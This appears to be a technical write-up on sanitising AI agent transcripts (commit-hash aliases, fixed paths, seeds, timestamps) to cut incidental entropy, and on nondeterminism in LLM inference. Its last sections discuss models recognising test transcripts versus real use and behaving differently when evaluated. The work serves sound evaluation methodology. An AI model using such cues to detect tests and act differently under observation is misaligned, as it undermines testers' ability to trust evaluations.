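$ pytest
Using --randomly-seed=2716094385
FAILED tests/test_session.py::test_expiry
1 failed, 11 passed in 0.53s
```

All the students have the same code and the same bug, so every value here that differs between them is incidental, including the five hashes. Git computes a hash partly from the author and the time, so the hashes differ between students and change every night, although the code stays the same.

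### Cleaning the transcript

The session identifier is the easiest detail to remove because none of the agent's commands use it. The harness leaves the line out, and engineers can still find the identifier in the monitoring data.

The agent may need the date, for example if the student mentions that the test passed yesterday. The task doesn't depend on the time of day, so the harness shortens the timestamp to `2026-11-12`.

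The user name appears in the working directory and four more times in the file listing, which prints each file's owner and group. The course runs all agents under an account called `agent`, in a real folder named `/work/project`, so no one has to search every tool result for the name. A full commit log would still print the student's name as the author, but the short form above doesn't.

The agent needs a way to refer to a commit in later commands, so the harness replaces each hash with an alias, from `commit-1` for the newest to `commit-5` for the oldest.

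The last two commands still print three changing values. The harness shortens the file times to the date in the printed listing but leaves the times on disk unchanged, because build tools such as `make` rely on them. The course also fixes the shuffle seed at 1234.

The harness prints the test duration as "under 1s", which is true of practically every run. Rounding to the nearest second would leave more variation. If durations vary around 0.53 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, about 38% of runs round to 0 and the rest to 1, which leaves almost a full bit of entropy.

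```
Date: 2026-11-12
Working directory: /work/project

$ git log --oneline -5
commit-1 Shorten session timeout
commit-2 Add password reset page
commit-3 Update dependencies
commit-4 Correct spelling in README
commit-5 Limit login attempts

$ ls -l src
-rw-r--r-- 1 agent agent 2318 Nov 12 login.py
-rw-r--r-- 1 agent agent 1094 Nov 12 session.py

$ pytest
Using --randomly-seed=1234
FAILED tests/test_session.py::test_expiry
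1 failed, 11 passed in under 1s
```

### How the harness handles aliases

The harness keeps a table for each session, with one row per commit, and uses it in both directions.

1. When a command finishes, the harness searches the output for hashes. It asks Git whether each candidate really names a commit, since a string like `27d8e61` could also be a product code. A commit that is new to the session gets the next free alias. The harness makes the replacement before the text enters the context.
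2. When the model generates a tool call, the harness puts the original hashes back before running it. `git show commit-1` becomes `git show e41b7d2`.
3. If the call contains an alias that isn't in the table, such as `commit-9`, the harness doesn't run the command. It returns an error that lists the valid aliases. Without this check, Git would receive the text `commit-9` and might find a branch with that name.
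4. The harness logs the text the model read, the original output and the table. A tester needs the first to replay the context exactly. An engineer who wants to inspect the commit in question needs the other two.

The harness must also restore hashes in the agent's final message, because the student won't know which commit `commit-1` refers to. It must do the same in commit messages and any other text that is kept after the session. If the harness summarises a long conversation or starts a sub-agent, it has to pass on the table, or `commit-2` could refer to two different commits.

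This check doesn't catch a valid alias for the wrong commit. A developer can reduce the damage by having the harness show the commit's title before it undoes anything.

### A script that compares a real hash

The table fails when a hash leaves the harness by a route that the developer forgot. Suppose the harness restores hashes in shell commands but not in files that the agent writes. Before undoing the faulty commit, the agent wants to make sure that it is still the latest one, so it saves a short script called `undo.sh`:

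```
if [ "$(git rev-parse --short HEAD)" = "commit-1" ]; then
  git revert --no-edit HEAD
else
  echo "A newer commit exists, stopping."
fi
```

The agent then runs `sh undo.sh`. This command contains no alias, so the harness has nothing to restore or reject. Inside the script, Git returns `e41b7d2`, which doesn't equal `commit-1`, so the script stops. The agent may now tell the student that somebody else has changed the project.

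Restoring hashes in written files fixes this case, but only if the harness restores the right form. A full Git hash has 40 digits, while `--short` prints seven here, so a script that compares that output with the full hash would also stop. The harness could restore whichever form the agent saw first, but that would break a script that asks Git for the full hash. Git accepts both forms, so aliases are fairly safe in arguments to Git commands, but they are riskier wherever a program compares hashes as plain text.

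Replacing text in files can also change text that should have been left alone. If a web page already contains a link target called `commit-1`, the harness would overwrite it with a hash. A more unusual label, such as `commit-ref-1`, makes this less likely, and the harness can search the project for the label before using it.

### Bits before and after

To count the bits across all users, we assume that the students are equally active and start their runs evenly through the year. The harness downloads a fresh copy of the project when a run starts, so the file times show the starting minute. The shuffle seed can be any 32-bit number.

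For the reruns, a tester has saved one student's files, including their modification times, and starts all runs within ten minutes on one night. The harness still generates a new session identifier for each run.

The table shows the Shannon entropy of all the incidental details together after each change.

| Transcript | All users (bits) | Reruns of the same files (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 194.3 | 168.6 |
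| Session identifier stripped | 72.3 | 46.6 |
| Time shortened to a date | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Path and account name fixed | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Hashes replaced by aliases | 56.4 | 37.4 |
| File times shortened to a date | 45.9 | 37.4 |
| Shuffle seed fixed | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| Test duration replaced | 8.5 | 0 |

Some changes remove less randomness than expected because the details overlap. The time of day carries 16.4 bits across all users, but shortening the timestamp to a date removes only 5.9, because the file listing still contains the hour and minute. The student's name in the path carries 10 bits, but fixing the path removes none of them until the harness also replaces the five hashes, which differ from student to student.

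After the first four changes, the context still has 56.4 bits across all users and 37.4 across reruns. An event that happens once in a million runs needs only 19.9 bits, which the line with the shuffle seed would supply by itself. In this example, a developer who cleaned the opening of the session but ignored the tool results would have achieved little.

The remaining 8.5 bits of variation across users come from the date. A fixed rule could still single out one day of the year, but a tester can cover every date with 365 runs.

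These totals hold only for this transcript. If the agent runs `date` or prints a memory address, a new value enters the context unless the harness has a rule for it. The table also excludes the wording of the request and everything that happens on the model's server.

### The wording of the request

The student's request is 77 characters long. The simplest estimate of its entropy is that length multiplied by the entropy of English per character. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists the classical values. Claude Shannon estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Cover and King found 1.25 to 1.35 bits by having people bet on the next character. Two later computer methods gave 1.46 and 1.77 bits. At these rates, the request carries between 46 and 136 bits.

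Language models give similar results. A model assigns a probability to each token of a real text as it comes, and the average surprise is an upper limit on the text's entropy. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, that is roughly 1 bit per character. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which counts the bits in short technical descriptions, also uses 1 bit per character, although it notes that technical English is usually more predictable than general English.

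A fixed rate is only a rough guide for a short message. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measures how surprise per character changes with the amount of preceding text. For ordinary web pages, it kept falling as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. The opening words of a text are therefore harder to predict than later ones, and 77 bits may be too low for a request with no earlier text.

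For testing, however, 77 bits is probably far too high. Such estimates measure how hard a sentence is to guess without knowing its topic. Most of those bits specify the task, namely that a test fails and the student wants a particular kind of help. Only the variation in wording among students who want the same thing is incidental. This is H(W|T), where W is the wording and T is the task.

For example, a student might write that the test "fails", "is failing", "is broken" or "doesn't pass". If the request contains four such choices, each with four equally likely options, there are 256 versions and 8 bits of entropy, about as much as the date provides. Typing errors, greetings and blank lines would add more.

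Repeated wording lowers the min-entropy. If half the students use a button on the course website that sends a standard request, the wording has at most 1 bit of min-entropy, although the other half of the messages can vary as much as before.

All the students have the same task, so the course can estimate this by counting matching pairs of requests in its logs. A thousand typed requests form 499,500 pairs, and if 2,000 of those pairs match, the wording has a Rényi entropy of about 8 bits.

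The wording adds no randomness when a tester reruns a saved request, because the student's sentence is saved with it. A test with only one version of the request therefore can't show whether the agent behaves differently when a student writes "please".

### The order and number of aliases

Short aliases can still vary between runs if the harness numbers them in an order that varies. In the cleaned transcript, the numbers follow the commit log, which lists the newest commit first. If the harness had sorted the hashes alphabetically before numbering them, the log would start with `commit-5`, `commit-3`, `commit-1`, `commit-4` and `commit-2`. Another student's log would have a different order, because the hashes are different. Five aliases have 120 possible orders, or 6.9 bits, so most of the 10 bits that the aliases were meant to remove would return.

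Numbering in order of appearance has a similar problem when the output order varies, as it does in a parallel search. If a search returns matches from eight files in random order, the order carries 15.3 bits, however short the file aliases are. The harness should sort such results by something stable, such as the file path, before assigning numbers.

The number of aliases depends on the agent's command. An agent that asks for ten commits, for example, gets ten aliases. This adds no variation beyond the agent's choice of command, which is already in the context.

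The cleaned tool results have the same length for every student, because each replacement is a fixed piece of text. The length of the whole context still varies with the request, but this adds nothing to the 8 bits for the wording. The alias for a tenth commit is one character longer, which depends only on how many commits the agent has looked at.

### Token sampling

Cleaning doesn't affect token sampling, so two reruns that begin with identical text soon have different contexts. The differences are in the model's own earlier output, which it can read.

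Small amounts of randomness in each token can add up quickly. If the tokens in an agent's opening remarks carried an average of half a bit each, well below the 3.7 bits for ordinary English, 40 tokens would contain the 20 bits that a one-in-a-million event requires. A model can also write a random string on purpose, as in the experiments with String Seed of Thought.

A tester who runs the model on their own server can make the draws repeatable with a sampling seed. *Deterministic Inference*, part of the documentation for the widely used serving program SGLang, explains that repeating a request with the same seed in deterministic mode gives the same response, even at temperatures above 0. The default seed in this mode is 42, so a tester who never changes it would get the same answer in every rerun. Sending the request with seeds 1 to 1,000 gives a thousand varied responses, and the tester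 can reproduce any of them later.

Users have less control over hosted models. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a seed setting that made outputs "mostly" identical, as long as the company didn't change its servers' configuration. OpenAI promised only a best effort, and in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on its forum describes the setting as deprecated. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the temperature and two related sampling settings have no effect on Claude 5 Sonnet.

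### Numerical differences between servers

Even with sampling switched off, the same context can produce different text. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds a second 4. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

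Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows how this affects language models. A server processes requests from several users in batches to use its graphics processors efficiently. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, often add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Users can't see how busy the server is, so to them the results vary at random. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens have almost the same probability, they can change which token ranks first.

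The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City".

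A text that turns up 78 times in 1,000 has a min-entropy of 3.7 bits, and 80 different texts have at most 6.3 bits of Shannon entropy. The choice between "Queens" and "New York City" contributed only 0.07 bits, so most of the variation came from later tokens. An agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens in a session has many more opportunities to diverge.

The researchers then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical.

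Later experiments found the same pattern in other models. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first difference, most pairs of outputs had almost no matching tokens. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the server load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

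The model can't read the batch size, so it can't use the load directly as a seed. Only the resulting token enters its context, as with token sampling. Batch size matters to a tester mainly because a strange action from the logs may not recur even with the same context and seed.

### Who uses deterministic inference

Two of the most popular open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now include batch-invariant modes, but neither enables them by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. It works on recent hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and the developers have tested it on several dozen models, including gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3.

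Speed is the main obstacle. In the original demonstration, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with batch-invariant kernels, or 42 after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for a deterministic answer could slow down all the others. A server with 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one of them had to be deterministic. They suggest this is why companies mostly reserve the method for debugging and verification.

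The slowdown from making output reproducible may be shrinking. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels reduce a server's throughput by up to 74%. Its system keeps the faster kernels and pads each batch to the same size while the model is generating text, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% compared with batch-invariant kernels. Detent, which fixes only the settings that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Both sets of figures come from the systems' own developers.

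At least one company reports using batch-invariant kernels for both training and everyday use, with what its developers call minimal overhead (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). But batch-dependent results could return as companies let AI agents write more of their kernels. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, checked 83 published kernels written by agents and found that the batch could change a request's result in 19 of them.

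Batch-invariant kernels also don't make different machines produce identical results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got identical results only with the same type of processor, software versions, number format and division of work between processors. Zhao and colleagues also exclude such changes from their guarantee. A company that serves one model from two generations of hardware should therefore expect some differences between their outputs.

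If a tester controls all of this and the tool results are also the same, rerunning the cleaned transcript produces the same output, token for token. The tester can then change a single detail, such as the date, and know that any difference in the output comes from that change. Without this control, the tester has to compare many runs of each version.

### The same cleaning in tests and in deployment

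Suppose the course cleans the transcripts in its tests but not in the product. The tests then contain no session identifier and only one path and one shuffle seed, while the students' runs contain fresh values with up to 194 bits of entropy. If an agent's behaviour depended on one of these values, a thousand test runs would reveal very little about it. Cleaning only the product's transcripts would be less serious but still wasteful, since the tests would include variation that no student's agent ever reads.

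A mismatch can also show the model that it is in a test. A folder called `/work/project` and commits called `commit-1` look artificial, but they don't help the model identify a test if the product uses them too. If they appear only in tests, they become a reliable sign of one.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which frontier models, when asked, distinguished test transcripts from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. In some of the studies the paper cites, making a model more or less aware of being tested changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about a test in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most a small effect on their answers.

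A model may recognise a test from its surroundings, its task or both. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute summarised tasks from records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, then ran these real tasks in their testing software. If a model can distinguish such a run from the original session, something in the surroundings is probably the cause. If it recognises only invented tasks as tests, the tasks themselves are the likelier cause.

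Cleaning can help only with the details surrounding the task. According to the case study, some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks testers look for arise in high-stakes work that companies probably don't give to models yet. A model could reasonably suspect a test from such a task alone, even if every path and timestamp were realistic.

The simplest way to keep tests and deployment alike is to put the cleaning rules in the harness and use the same version of it for both. Separate rules for the test system tend to diverge from the product's as developers add tools and change output formats.

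To check for remaining differences, the developers can mix 100 cleaned transcripts from students with 100 from tests of the same exercise and ask a model which are which. Guessing would get about 100 of the 200 right, and would reach 114 or more only about 3% of the time. If the model scores that high, the developers can remove one suspected difference at a time and repeat the check with new transcripts. A score near 100 is less conclusive, because another model might notice a difference that this one missed.
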